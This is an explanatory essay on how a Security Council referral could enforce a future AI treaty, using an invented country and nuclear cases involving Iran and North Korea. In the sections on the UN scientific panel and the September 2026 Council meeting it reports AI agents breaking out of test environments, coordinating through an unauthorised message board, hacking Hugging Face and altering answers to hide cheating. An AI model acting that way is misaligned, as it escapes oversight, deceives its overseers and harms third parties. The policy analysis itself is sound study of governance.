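# The UN Security Council, the veto and the enforcement of AI agreements

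## What is a Security Council referral, and why might an AI agreement need one?

The United Nations Security Council is the UN body with primary responsibility for international peace and security. It has fifteen members. Five of them (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) are permanent and have a veto, so a substantive decision fails if any one of them votes against it, even if the other fourteen vote in favour. This arrangement dates from 1945, when the victors of the Second World War founded the UN. The other ten members serve two-year terms. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Does the UN Security Council Do?*, the General Assembly elects them by a two-thirds majority, with a fixed number of seats for each region of the world.

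All 193 UN member states have one vote each in the General Assembly and can discuss any subject there, but its resolutions on peace and security are only recommendations. The Security Council has a narrower remit, but the UN Charter, the organisation's founding treaty, requires every member state to comply with its decisions. Chapter VII of the Charter also lets the Council impose sanctions or authorise force. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told one Council session that no other body or ad hoc coalition can legally require all member states to comply with decisions on peace and security, as the Namibian news site nbcnews.na reported.

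A referral is a formal report in which the body that runs a treaty tells the Security Council that a state has broken its obligations, or that inspectors cannot verify whether it has. The best-known example involves the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes to check that nobody diverts material to weapons. Its statute obliges it to notify the Council when its work raises questions within the Council's competence. An AI agreement, meaning any treaty that would limit or monitor the development of advanced AI, could have an inspection agency that reports to the Council in the same way. Neither the agreement nor the agency exists yet, so the evidence about referrals comes from other fields, mostly nuclear and chemical weapons, and what it implies for AI is inference.

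### Four steps from a breach to a response

A case against a state that breaks an agreement can go through four steps: detection, a noncompliance finding, referral to the Security Council, and enforcement. Different people take these steps, and a case can stop after any of them, so a state that is caught may never be referred to the Council, or may be referred and face no penalty.

Suppose a treaty bans training runs above a certain amount of computation unless the AI agency has licensed them. A training run is the process, often weeks or months long, in which a model learns from data on thousands of specialised chips. A country called Norland has joined the treaty. The agency's inspectors notice that a data centre Norland registered for weather forecasting has drawn full power continuously for five weeks, and that several thousand chips are missing from its declared inventory. They ask for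 the operating logs and receive them with gaps. This stage, detection, is a technical judgement that could be wrong, since the forecasters may have been busy and the chips may be in a warehouse.

The inspectors cannot declare Norland in breach themselves. They report to the agency's director, who takes the file to a governing board of member states. The board votes on whether Norland has broken its obligations, and if the vote passes, the result is a finding of noncompliance. The board members who vote are diplomats, and they will have read their governments' instructions as well as the technical file.

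The board might stop there and give Norland a few weeks to shut the cluster down, or it can send the case to the Security Council, which is called a referral. A referral puts the case before the Council but doesn't oblige it to act. Enforcement starts only when the Council adopts a decision, such as ordering every state to stop selling chips to Norland, and any permanent member can veto that decision.

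Article XII.C of the IAEA's statute requires the director general to report noncompliance to the Board of Governors. The Board should then call on the state to correct the noncompliance, and it must report the case to all IAEA members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. *Exposing nuclear non-compliance*, an analysis of that article, divides the reporting into steps, beginning with the inspectors. The last three steps can happen one after another or all at once.

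A referral can also come long after a finding of noncompliance. The IAEA Board found Iran in noncompliance on 12 June 2025, over uranium traces at undeclared sites that the agency had spent years investigating. It referred Iran to the Council fifteen months later, on 9 September 2026, after Israel and the United States had bombed Iran's nuclear facilities. The referral required a separate resolution, Murphy (2026) reported for Reuters in *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. Twenty-three states voted for it, three voted against and eight abstained. China and Russia voted against it but could not block it, because the Board decides such questions by a majority of those voting and no member has a veto. Both countries can veto action in the Council, which is why Murphy thought concrete action there unlikely.

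If Norland's training run takes three months, a fifteen-month delay would mean that the model is finished, and perhaps copied to other countries, more than a year before the Council takes up the case. Such a delay may be tolerable for a stock of uranium, which somebody still has to enrich further and build into a weapon, but a trained model is more or less ready to use when the run ends.

### Why a treaty body cannot do the job alone

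The drafters of an AI agreement could leave enforcement to the agreement's own agency, but treaty bodies have few ways to punish a state. The IAEA can suspend or end the technical assistance it gives a state, and its General Conference, where all its members sit, can suspend a member's privileges by a two-thirds vote. It can otherwise only report violations. Losing assistance may do little to deter a government that has decided to build a weapon and has the means.

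An AI agency would probably be worse off. If it rewarded compliance with access to shared computing power or safety research, the states best able to carry out a huge training run in secret would lose the least if the agency withdrew that access, because they already own the most chips and employ the most researchers.

A treaty also binds only the states that join it. Norland's fellow members may have promised to stop selling it chips if it cheats, but a country outside the treaty could keep selling them or offer to host Norland's next training run. Many states could well stay outside an AI treaty. *Silicon Sovereigns* (Chesterman, 2025) notes that a UN advisory body examined some of the most prominent efforts at international AI governance and found that the seven wealthy countries of the G7 were party to all of them, while more than a hundred other states were party to none. A Council decision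 would bind those states whether or not they had signed anything.

According to Chesterman, by 2022 industry had released all but three of the dozens of significant machine-learning models that Stanford's AI Index tracked, so a breach of an AI agreement might well begin inside a company, possibly without the government's knowledge. The treaty and the Council both work through governments, so the board would have to decide whether Norland itself had broken its obligations by failing to control a company on its territory.

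A formal referral would also give other governments an inspectors' file and a board vote to help them judge an accusation. Any UN member can bring a dispute to the Council's attention without waiting for an agency, but if the United States accused China of a secret training run, or the reverse, other governments would mostly be choosing which rival to believe. This advantage has limits. Iran's mission dismissed the September vote as "a political resolution", Murphy reported, and a state accused over AI could be expected to say much the same.

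### Where things stand in December 2026

No binding global agreement limits advanced AI, so there is currently nothing to refer to the Security Council. The European Union's AI Act is binding, but it governs only one market. In the United States, a group of executives signed an agreement with President Donald Trump in September 2026 that focused mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

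In August 2025 the General Assembly adopted, without a vote, the terms of two new UN institutions for AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has forty members, who write reports on the technology's opportunities, risks and impacts. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments, companies and others together to compare what they are doing. Neither has the power to enforce anything. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) explain in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* that the panel's reports are not meant to be prescriptive and that both mandates cover only non-military AI. They might therefore not cover Norland's data centre if it stood on an army base.

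The panel showed what it can do in September 2026, when it published an account of how AI agents built by OpenAI had broken out of their testing environments in July, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The account was useful, but it came after the fact. The panel has no inspectors, and there was no international limit that anyone could have broken.

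The Security Council held its first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, under a British presidency, and its second in December 2024, under an American one, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). On 23 September 2026 France convened ministers for the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI systems, including the loss of human control. In response, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) summarised China's position as a call for shared global governance.

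At the same meeting, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted systems that would let states verify one another's commitments, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). A ban with verification would be close to the kind of treaty that could lead to a referral.

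Days later the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI risks and benefits and to open a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The terms in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) do not limit either country's models. The channel may well help in an emergency, but it creates no obligation that either side could accuse the other of breaking.

Calls to slow the development of the most advanced AI have grown, including from within the industry. Executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead, The Brussels Times reported. On 23 November 2026, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, Guterres asked states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent and credible oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks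 worldwide* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that effective cooperation would mean agreeing on common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to evaluate and verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). No board can find noncompliance until states agree on both the baselines and the methods.

### The IAEA as a model

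Proposals for an AI agency usually start from the IAEA because it already sets standards, inspects and verifies, and because AI, like nuclear technology, has peaceful uses but could also do harm on a global scale. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. It finds several recurring objections to the comparison: software is much harder to monitor than nuclear material, AI develops faster than institutions respond, private companies play a leading part, governments disagree about the danger, and the IAEA has had trouble enforcing its own rules. Some of the researchers it covers propose that inspectors track advanced chips, which are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain. Tracking chips would answer part of the monitoring objection, but chips are harder to detect than radioactive material, and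 once somebody releases a trained model, it may be too late to control the hardware that produced it.

Tracking chips does not address the enforcement objection, which is more serious for AI than it has been for the IAEA. Iran has no veto, so it needs friends in the Council to block action against it. The United States and China are the states most able to break a limit on advanced AI, because the companies that build the most capable models are there, and both are permanent members. If Norland were either of them, the inspectors could still detect the run, and a board that voted by majority could still find a breach and refer it to the Council. The accused state could then veto any sanctions against itself.

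## What can the Council order, and does AI count as a threat to the peace?

Suppose that Norland, the invented country with the suspicious data centre, has no veto and that no permanent member wants to protect it. The AI agency's board has referred the case to the Council, which has taken it up. The Council's options depend on a few articles of the UN Charter, most of them in Chapter VII. The Council has never applied them to an AI project, so any prediction about Norland has to be based on the Charter's text and on how the Council has handled weapons, terrorism and disease.

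### From a finding to the use of force

Under Article 39, the Council must determine that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression before it can impose anything under Chapter VII. The agency's finding of noncompliance would not settle this. The Council would have to make its own judgement about the training run, since a breach of the treaty may endanger no one and states that never joined it can still endanger many people. In practice, the Council does not always state its determination explicitly. Its first sanctions resolution on North Korea, in 2006, contained an explicit determination of a threat, but its first on Iran, two months later, only expressed concern about proliferation.

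The Charter bars the UN from intervening in essentially domestic matters, except through enforcement under Chapter VII. Norland would probably argue that activity in a data centre on its own soil is a domestic matter, but that argument fails once the Council has found a threat to the peace.

Under Article 40 the Council can call for provisional measures, which are meant to keep a situation from getting worse while members decide what else to do. These measures do not prejudge who is right, so they would suit a case built on gaps in an operating log. The Council could tell Norland to suspend the run, keep its power records and let inspectors count the chips. In a close precedent from July 2006, the Council invoked Article 40 to require Iran to suspend uranium enrichment, as the IAEA had already asked, but Iran went on enriching.

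If Norland paused training, it would lose time but not work, because developers save copies of a partly trained model at intervals and can resume from the latest one. That makes a pause easier to comply with but also easier to cheat on, because somebody could carry the saved copy to another data centre and resume training there.

Article 41 covers measures short of force. It lists cutting economic relations, transport links and communications, and breaking off diplomatic relations, but only as examples. In 1993 the Council used Chapter VII to create a criminal court for the former Yugoslavia, and in 1995 that court's appeal judges held that Article 41 was broad enough to allow it. In Norland's case, the Council could order a permanent end to the run, forbid all states from supplying advanced chips or the machines that make them, freeze the assets of the company involved and ban its directors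 from travelling.

A ban on chip transfers would not stop Norland's engineers from renting processors in another country's data centre and using them over the internet, so the Council would have to cover cloud computing as well. The Charter lets it interrupt telegraph, radio and "other means of communication", which seems wide enough. Taiwan is a more awkward gap, because its factories make most of the world's most advanced AI chips and it is not a UN member. But the Council tends to address its sanctions to "all States" rather than to UN members, and Taiwan has chosen to apply those on North Korea, so this gap is probably more legal than practical.

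The Council could also order Norland to delete a model it had already trained. In 1991, after the Gulf War, it required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons under international supervision. Inspectors could watch workers destroy shells and missiles, but a trained model is a set of files, so Norland could delete one copy in front of inspectors and keep another on a hidden drive.

Article 42 lets the Council use force when it considers that measures under Article 41 would be inadequate or have proved to be, so it doesn't have to try sanctions first. The UN has no army. The Charter's drafters expected states to sign agreements placing troops at the Council's disposal, but no state ever did. The Council instead authorises willing governments to act, as it did in 1990 after Iraq invaded Kuwait. It could authorise navies to search ships for smuggled chips or, at the extreme, an air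 strike on the data centre, which would be easy to find because it is large, fixed and uses a lot of power. A strike would end a run in progress, but it would do little about a model that had already been copied elsewhere. The Council has never clearly authorised force solely to stop a weapons programme, so authorising it to stop a computer program would be a big step.

Article 25 of the UN Charter obliges every member to comply with the Council's decisions, even if it voted against them or had no seat when the Council took them. But the duty covers only decisions, and much of what the Council adopts consists of requests. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, advised in 1971 that telling whether a resolution is binding requires looking at its wording, the debates behind it and the Charter articles it invokes. Diplomats therefore argue over which verbs a resolution uses.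 States must stop selling chips to Norland if the Council "decides" that they shall, but they may continue if it only "urges" them to stop.

Article 25 also binds governments rather than companies. Norland's government would have to halt the run under its own law, and every chip-exporting country would have to turn the Council's ban into licensing rules that its customs officers can apply, which would take weeks at best.

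Article 103 gives obligations under the Charter priority over obligations under any other treaty. If a chip exporter had a trade agreement with Norland, the Council's ban would override it. The ban would even override the AI agreement itself if that agreement promised its members access to computing power for peaceful purposes. The rule counted against Libya in 1992, when it asked the International Court of Justice to protect it from American and British pressure to hand over two men suspected of bombing an airliner over Lockerbie. Libya relied on an aviation treaty that let it try them at home. Three days after the hearings closed, the Council ordered Libya to comply, and the Court refused Libya's request because the Council's order appeared to prevail over the treaty.

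National and regional courts have been less deferential. In 2008 the European Union's highest court struck down the EU measure that carried out a UN asset freeze against Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, because he had no proper chance to contest the accusations. An AI company sanctioned on the basis of classified evidence about a training run could try the same argument.

### What the Council has treated as a threat

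The Charter's drafters had invading armies in mind, but they left "threat to the peace" undefined. In 1995 the Yugoslavia court's judges described it as more of a political concept than a legal one. They added that the Council must stay within the UN's purposes and principles, but no court routinely checks whether it does, so for most purposes a situation counts as a threat to the peace if the Council has the votes to call it one.

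The Council has called more and more things a threat to the peace since the Cold War ended. On 31 January 1992, at its first meeting of heads of state and government, it issued a presidential statement, which requires the agreement of all fifteen members but isn't binding. In it, the Council declared the proliferation of weapons of mass destruction a threat to international peace and security, and its members promised to take appropriate measures over any violations the IAEA reported to them. The statement is perhaps the most useful precedent for an AI agreement, because it concerned a danger that had mostly not happened yet, covered a whole category of conduct rather than one country, and let governments know in advance that the Council would take a referral seriously.

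In Resolution 2177 of September 2014, the Council determined that the extent of the Ebola outbreak in West Africa was a threat to international peace and security, the first time it had said this of a disease. The vote was unanimous, and about 130 states co-sponsored the text. But the resolution didn't invoke Chapter VII or impose sanctions. It mostly called on states to lift border restrictions and send help, and the Council adopted it after more than two thousand people had died. If the Council waited for comparable evidence of harm from an AI system, it might not act until after the harm that an AI agreement was supposed to prevent.

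The Council had more trouble agreeing on COVID-19. The United States and China, which are also the leading AI states, argued for months over whether a resolution should mention the World Health Organization. When the Council passed one in July 2020, it used weaker wording, that the pandemic was "likely to endanger" peace and security.

The Council's failure to adopt a resolution on climate change is the clearest warning for AI. In December 2021 Ireland and Niger proposed a resolution that would have made climate-related security risks a regular part of the UN's work on preventing conflict. It would not have limited anyone's emissions. More than a hundred states co-sponsored it and twelve Council members voted for it, but Russia vetoed it, India voted against and China abstained. Opponents mainly objected that climate change was a scientific and economic subject that belonged in other forums.

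Whether the Council would find that AI threatens the peace probably depends on the kind of case before it. If Norland were training a model to help design a pathogen, members could rely on what they said about weapons in 1992. If Norland had defied an agency that most of the world had joined, members would at least have a named state, a case file and a deadline. A general finding that advanced AI might escape human control would be much harder to reach, because no particular state would be at fault and the finding would affect a large industry in several members' own economies. Climate change was in roughly the same position.

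### Resolutions that bind every state

Most Chapter VII resolutions deal with one crisis, but a few times the Council has imposed general rules on every state, much as a legislature would. The best-known examples date from 2001 and 2004, and advocates of a binding AI resolution can point to both.

The earlier one is resolution 1373, which the Council adopted unanimously on 28 September 2001, seventeen days after the attacks on New York and Washington. Under Chapter VII, it required all states to make financing terrorism a crime, freeze terrorists' assets and deny them refuge. States had ninety days to report on what they had done to a new committee of all fifteen Council members. Much of the content came from a 1999 treaty on terrorist financing that only a handful of states had ratified and that was not yet in force. The resolution made these rules compulsory for all states immediately,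 with no end date.

The Council adopted Resolution 1540 in April 2004, after investigators exposed the network through which the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had sold nuclear technology abroad. It forbids states to help non-state actors obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and requires states to outlaw such attempts and control sensitive materials and exports. Its preamble repeats the finding, from the Council's 1992 statement, that proliferation is a threat to the peace. The Council took twelve years to turn that statement into law. The resolution also states that it does not alter any state's rights and duties under the main weapons treaties or the responsibilities of the IAEA.

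Several governments thought the Council was exceeding its powers. Pakistan, then a Council member, and India, which was not, objected to its acting as a lawmaker. States normally take on legal obligations by negotiating and ratifying treaties, which they can decline to join. Here fifteen governments were writing rules for everyone else, and the five with a veto were also the five recognised nuclear powers.

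Defenders reply that every UN member has already consented, because by joining it accepted a Charter that lets the Council decide what threatens the peace and requires members to obey its decisions. Article 39 does not limit the Council to a single country or crisis. The Council also held an open debate on the draft of resolution 1540 and revised the text. The resolution let each state choose how to carry it out, and Pakistan eventually voted for it.

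This reply seems right about the law but is weaker on legitimacy, and would be weaker still for AI. The United States and China would be writing rules about an industry they lead, for more than a hundred countries that have had no part in the main governance efforts so far. They could soften the objection by giving the resolution an expiry date, so that it lapsed unless states agreed on a treaty first, or by asking the General Assembly to endorse the text beforehand. Neither step has much precedent in the law-making resolutions, and both would take time.

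### What the Council has said about AI

The Council has discussed AI fairly often but decided very little. At the British-led meeting of July 2023, Guterres said he would welcome a new UN body for AI and named the IAEA as one possible model. Antony Blinken, then the American Secretary of State, chaired the second meeting, in December 2024. There, Britain's deputy ambassador, James Kariuki, thanked the United States for its leadership in governing AI, including the General Assembly's first resolution on the subject (*AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*).

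South Korea convened the third meeting on 24 September 2025, and its president chaired it. Slovenia's president asked for regular briefings on AI from the Secretary-General and said her country would consider concrete action by the Council, according to the UN's transcript. Guyana's foreign minister came closest to the language of Article 39, describing the misuse of AI as a threat to international peace and security. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told members that agreements on AI would need new verification technology because countries may not trust each other.

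Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a briefing published the day before the debate, found broad agreement among members that AI could threaten international peace and security if misused. That would include a terrorist using a model to plan an attack, but not a company that trains a powerful system in good faith and then loses control of it. Such a loss of control is the main reason for wanting a limit on training runs.

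The Council took up that danger on 23 September 2026. Bengio, now co-chair of the UN's scientific panel, reminded ministers of the AI agents' breakouts that summer and said the agents had also changed their answers to hide their cheating, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*. He called for governments to license the most advanced systems. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe, and asked for common standards and fast incident reporting, according to Xinhua. Amodei wanted common tests for loss of control, in addition to the narrow agreements and verification he had already proposed. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, which the agents had attacked, also favoured mandatory disclosure but warned against fear-based narratives and science-fiction imagery.

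On 24 November 2026 the Council returned to the subject in an open debate on technology and conflict resolution. According to Xinhua, Guterres told members that they had a special duty to stop competition over new technologies from destabilising international peace, and that the countries with the greatest AI capabilities had the greatest responsibility.

No state appears to have tabled a draft resolution on AI at any of these meetings. Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists the Council's documents on the subject up to August 2025: two meeting records and a presidential statement from October 2024, in which members committed to considering scientific advances more systematically. On 31 December 2025 Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece issued a joint statement recalling the Council's responsibility for peace and security. They avoided taking a position on AI governance,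 and the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* attributes this to divisions among UN members over whether the Council should have any role in governing AI. A new informal Council group of experts on technology held its first meeting on 18 November 2026, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026).

New York University's Center on International Cooperation has examined why so much discussion has led to so little. The Center on International Cooperation's *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict*, published in September 2026 with the subtitle "Aware but Unwired", identifies five gaps:

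- The Council has no structured access to technical expertise on AI risks.
- It does not consistently consider AI in its work on particular countries.
- Its existing mechanisms struggle to establish who is responsible for AI-enabled harm.
- It has not worked out what AI means for finding a threat to the peace under Article 39.
- It lags behind the rest of the UN in using AI for its own work, such as monitoring sanctions.

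The paper is mostly about AI in conflict, including targeting, cyberattacks and disinformation, rather than limits on training. But Norland's case would run into several of the same gaps. Fifteen ambassadors, with no technical staff of their own, would receive a file about power consumption and missing chips and have to decide whether it met an unwritten standard. The Center recommends that the Council clarify how AI relates to Article 39. It advises against waiting for a dedicated AI committee or agenda item, because the permanent members don't agree enough to create one.

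The Council could follow that advice by issuing a presidential statement modelled on the one from 1992. It could say that serious violations of an AI agreement would threaten the peace, and that members would act on reports from the AI agency. The statement would not be binding, but Norland would know the Council's position before it switched on the cluster, and the Council could avoid a long argument about whether the subject fell within its remit. However, such statements need the agreement of all fifteen members, so even an elected member could block it.

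### Where the permanent members stand

The American position has changed most. Within a year of the United States chairing the December 2024 meeting, Michael Kratsios told the Council that the United States would "totally reject" international bodies' efforts to assert centralised control of AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. In September 2026, Kratsios warned against global governance and said that worries about control were no reason to pause development, as Borenstein and Peltz (2026) reported in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could…*. Trump had said the day before that the United States would reject efforts to control the technology.

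China wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, called in September 2026 for a global framework with broad consensus, according to Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026), and The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight within the UN. These statements don't show support for Chapter VII measures. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reported that Fu also insisted that every country may choose its own AI technology, and warned against forcing countries to take sides and against what he called "digital hegemony". In November he urged states to avoid "overstretching the concept of national security" and erecting technological barriers, according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026).

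Those phrases read as complaints about American export controls on chips. A Council order to cut off Norland's chips would also be a technological barrier justified by security, though China could say that a measure the Council agreed on is different from one Washington imposed alone. China has accepted Council trade bans before, against North Korea.

Russia's objection is about jurisdiction. At the September 2026 meeting, its deputy representative agreed that humans must keep control of AI, but said that each state should decide on its own controls and that international dialogue should be intergovernmental and based on consensus, according to Shang and Tan's (2026) Chinese-language report for Xinhua, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*. Security Council Report noted that Russia had earlier worried that the Council might pre-empt UN talks on cybersecurity and autonomous weapons. A state that thinks controls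 are a national matter would have trouble voting for a global limit on training runs, although it might still vote to punish a country that had accepted such a limit and broken it.

France has done the most to bring AI within the Council's remit. It argued in September 2026 that AI makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain, which would put the technology within that remit, according to the Center on International Cooperation. Its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, also urged states to agree on rules within the UN and to strengthen safeguards. Britain is nearly as worried but has turned to the G20, a group of large economies, for a remedy. Ed Miliband, the foreign secretary, told the Council that it could not ignore the AI companies' warnings "because they are right", then said that Britain would use its G20 leadership to seek a single set of global safety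 standards, ABC News reported.

### Could the Council pass a resolution 1540 for AI?

Such a resolution is easy to draft. Acting under Chapter VII, the Council would decide that all states must forbid unlicensed training runs above a certain size, keep a register of advanced chips, control their export and report to a committee. The resolution would also apply to countries outside any AI agreement, and in principle the Council could pass it in an afternoon.

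A resolution imposing global controls on AI would almost certainly fail today, because the United States opposes such controls, Russia wants national ones, and either could veto it. Positions can change, as the American one did between 2024 and 2025, so this forecast is more reliable for the next year or two than for the next ten.

The precedents are also of limited use for AI. Resolution 1540 required little of the permanent members, because it was aimed at smugglers and terrorists and left their own arsenals alone. It defines a non-state actor as someone who is not acting under the lawful authority of a state. An AI resolution with the same definition would cover a company that trained a model in defiance of its government, but not a government laboratory or a company whose government had approved the training run. To reach the most capable models, the Council would have to cover state-approved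 work too, and the heaviest duties would then fall on companies in the United States and China.

A resolution on AI would also be harder to draft. In 2001 the Council could take its wording from a finished treaty, and in 2004 it could rely on decades of agreement about what nuclear, chemical and biological weapons are. States have no comparable agreement on which AI systems are too dangerous to build or how to measure them. The 2001 and 2004 resolutions also depend on governments to carry them out. Nearly every state has filed at least one report under resolution 1540, but the committee that reads the reports cannot punish a country for weak export controls.

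A resolution confined to weapons and terrorism would have a better chance of passing. Resolution 1540 already requires states to outlaw helping a non-state actor to make a biological weapon. The Council could specify that this includes help from an AI model, and require states to make developers test their models for it. The resolution could also include Amodei's proposed ban on using AI to develop such weapons. Statements from the main powers are compatible with this approach. Fu called for a crackdown on terrorists' misuse of AI, Xinhua reported, and Trump told the General Assembly in September 2025 that the United States would lead an effort to use AI to enforce the ban on biological weapons.

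Even this might be slow. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) reports that in September 2026, twenty-five years after the attacks that led to resolution 1373, the Council was preparing its first presidential statement on terrorism in five years. The talks had reportedly been tense and were partly about new language on technology. A resolution on AI and biological weapons would also do nothing about Norland's training run unless somebody could show that the model was meant for a weapon or likely to help a terrorist build one.

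## What happened when nuclear cases were referred?

No AI case has reached the Security Council, but the Council has received nuclear cases since 1991. VCDNP (2022), a research centre in Vienna, counted six cases of noncompliance with IAEA safeguards, which are the agency's inspections and its accounting of nuclear material. The states were Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. Since then the IAEA has found Iran in breach again, and it has now referred each of Iran and North Korea to the Council twice. North Korea has nuclear weapons, and the United States and Israel went to war with Iran in 2026. These cases are the best evidence of what an AI agency could expect from a referral, although they are few and concern a different technology.

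### How a nuclear case reaches the Council

Under Article XII.C of the IAEA's 1957 statute, inspectors "shall" report noncompliance to the director general, who "shall" pass the report to the Board of Governors, which "shall" report the noncompliance to the Security Council. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* calls this process clear and automatic in theory. In practice, the Board can slow it down, because the Board decides whether the inspectors' findings amount to noncompliance and the article sets no deadline for its report.

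Paragraph 19 of the standard safeguards agreement, which the Board approved in the early 1970s, provides another route to the Council. The Board need only find that the agency cannot confirm that all of a state's nuclear material has stayed out of weapons. Inspectors don't have to prove that anyone is building a bomb, so missing records or denied access could be enough. But here the Board "may" report to the Council rather than "shall", and it must first give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it. The Board can rely on both provisions at once. In its June 2026 resolution on Iran, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (IAEA, 2026), the Board recalled a finding of noncompliance under Article XII.C and also used the wording of paragraph 19. (The NPT is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons.) If Norland's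 agency had a rule like paragraph 19, the gaps in the operating logs might be enough for a referral, even if nobody ever found the missing chips.

The Board has thirty-five members. It chooses thirteen itself, mainly for their advanced nuclear technology, and the IAEA's full membership elects the other twenty-two. The Council's five permanent members all sit on the Board in practice, but they have no veto there. Abstentions don't count towards the majority, so seventeen votes, fewer than half the Board, were enough to find Syria in noncompliance in 2011.

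### North Korea, 1993 and 2003

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but let its inspection agreement take effect only in April 1992. It then declared about 90 grams of plutonium, which it said came from reprocessing damaged fuel once, in 1990. Inspectors' samples from the reprocessing plant suggested the country had separated plutonium several times, and American satellite photographs showed two sites that looked like undeclared waste stores. In February 1993 the Board asked for access to both sites. North Korea announced on 12 March that it would leave the NPT.

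On 1 April 1993 the Board found North Korea in noncompliance and referred it to the Council in the same resolution. Twenty-eight members voted in favour, China and Libya voted against, and four abstained. The Council responded on 11 May with resolution 825, which passed by thirteen votes to none, with China and Pakistan abstaining. It called on North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal and let inspectors do their work, but imposed no penalty and set no deadline.

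North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June 1993, a day before it would have taken effect, after talks with the United States. The dispute over how much plutonium it had already made continued. In May 1994 North Korea began unloading about 8,000 fuel rods from its reactor without letting inspectors sample them properly, which destroyed much of the evidence. The Board suspended most technical assistance on 10 June, and three days later North Korea left the IAEA. The United States circulated ideas for Council sanctions but never put them to a vote, because former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang and helped open negotiations. In October 1994 the two governments agreed that North Korea would freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two power reactors.

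The freeze lasted about eight years, with IAEA inspectors monitoring the site, so the first referral was not a complete failure. The referral made the case international, and the prospect of sanctions may have helped the negotiators. But the Council had only made a request, and the freeze came from a bargain between two states.

That bargain collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December and announced on 10 January 2003 that it was leaving the NPT. On 12 February the Board referred North Korea to the Council again, by thirty-one votes to none. Russia and Cuba abstained, and China voted in favour this time. The Council's members discussed the case on 9 April but could not agree even on a statement. The second referral therefore produced less than the first, despite a much larger majority in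 Vienna. Meanwhile, North Korea reprocessed the 8,000 rods.

In July 2006, after North Korea launched several missiles, the Council required states to stop trading missile parts with it but did not invoke Chapter VII. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon on 9 October 2006, and five days later the Council agreed on the first Chapter VII sanctions against it, thirteen and a half years after the first referral. The Council unanimously imposed further sanctions after each later nuclear test.

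| Nuclear test | Resolution | Days after the test | Main additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2006 | 1718 | 5 | Bans on major weapons, nuclear and missile goods, and luxury goods; asset freezes |
| 25 May 2009 | 1874 | 18 | Ban on nearly all arms exports; wider cargo inspections |
| 12 February 2013 | 2094 | 23 | Controls on banking and bulk cash |
| 6 January 2016 | 2270 | 56 | Limits on coal and iron exports; inspection of all cargo |
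| 9 September 2016 | 2321 | 82 | Cap on coal exports |
| 3 September 2017 | 2375 | 8 | Ban on textile exports; cap on refined oil imports |

The Council passed four more resolutions between 2013 and 2017 in response to satellite or missile launches. The last, resolution 2397 of December 2017, limited North Korea's refined oil imports to 500,000 barrels a year and ordered states to send most North Korean workers home. By then the sanctions covered most of the country's legal exports. They made North Korea poorer and its weapons programme more expensive, but the country kept its weapons, and outside estimates now put its arsenal at several dozen warheads.

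The Council evidently found it much easier to act on an explosion that seismographs had recorded around the world than on a laboratory's inference about old plutonium. An AI agency's evidence would mostly resemble the plutonium case, because power records and missing chips are circumstantial and a training run produces nothing like an explosion's seismic signal.

### Iran, 2002 to 2010

Iran's first case moved faster, though the official dates leave out a long delay at the start. In August 2002 an Iranian exile group revealed two secret nuclear sites. By November 2003 the director general had reported that Iran had concealed enrichment and other nuclear work for many years. The Board deplored Iran's "failures and breaches" that month but avoided the word noncompliance, which would have obliged it to report Iran to the Security Council. Britain, France and Germany had just persuaded Iran to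 suspend enrichment, and most governments wanted to give their talks a chance.

The talks broke down in August 2005, when Iran resumed converting uranium into the gas that centrifuges enrich. On 24 September the Board found Iran in noncompliance by twenty-two votes to one. Venezuela voted against, and twelve members abstained, including China and Russia. The Board put off reporting the case to the Security Council, resolving to decide the report's "timing and content" later. This complied with the literal wording of Article XII.C and gave Iran a few more months.

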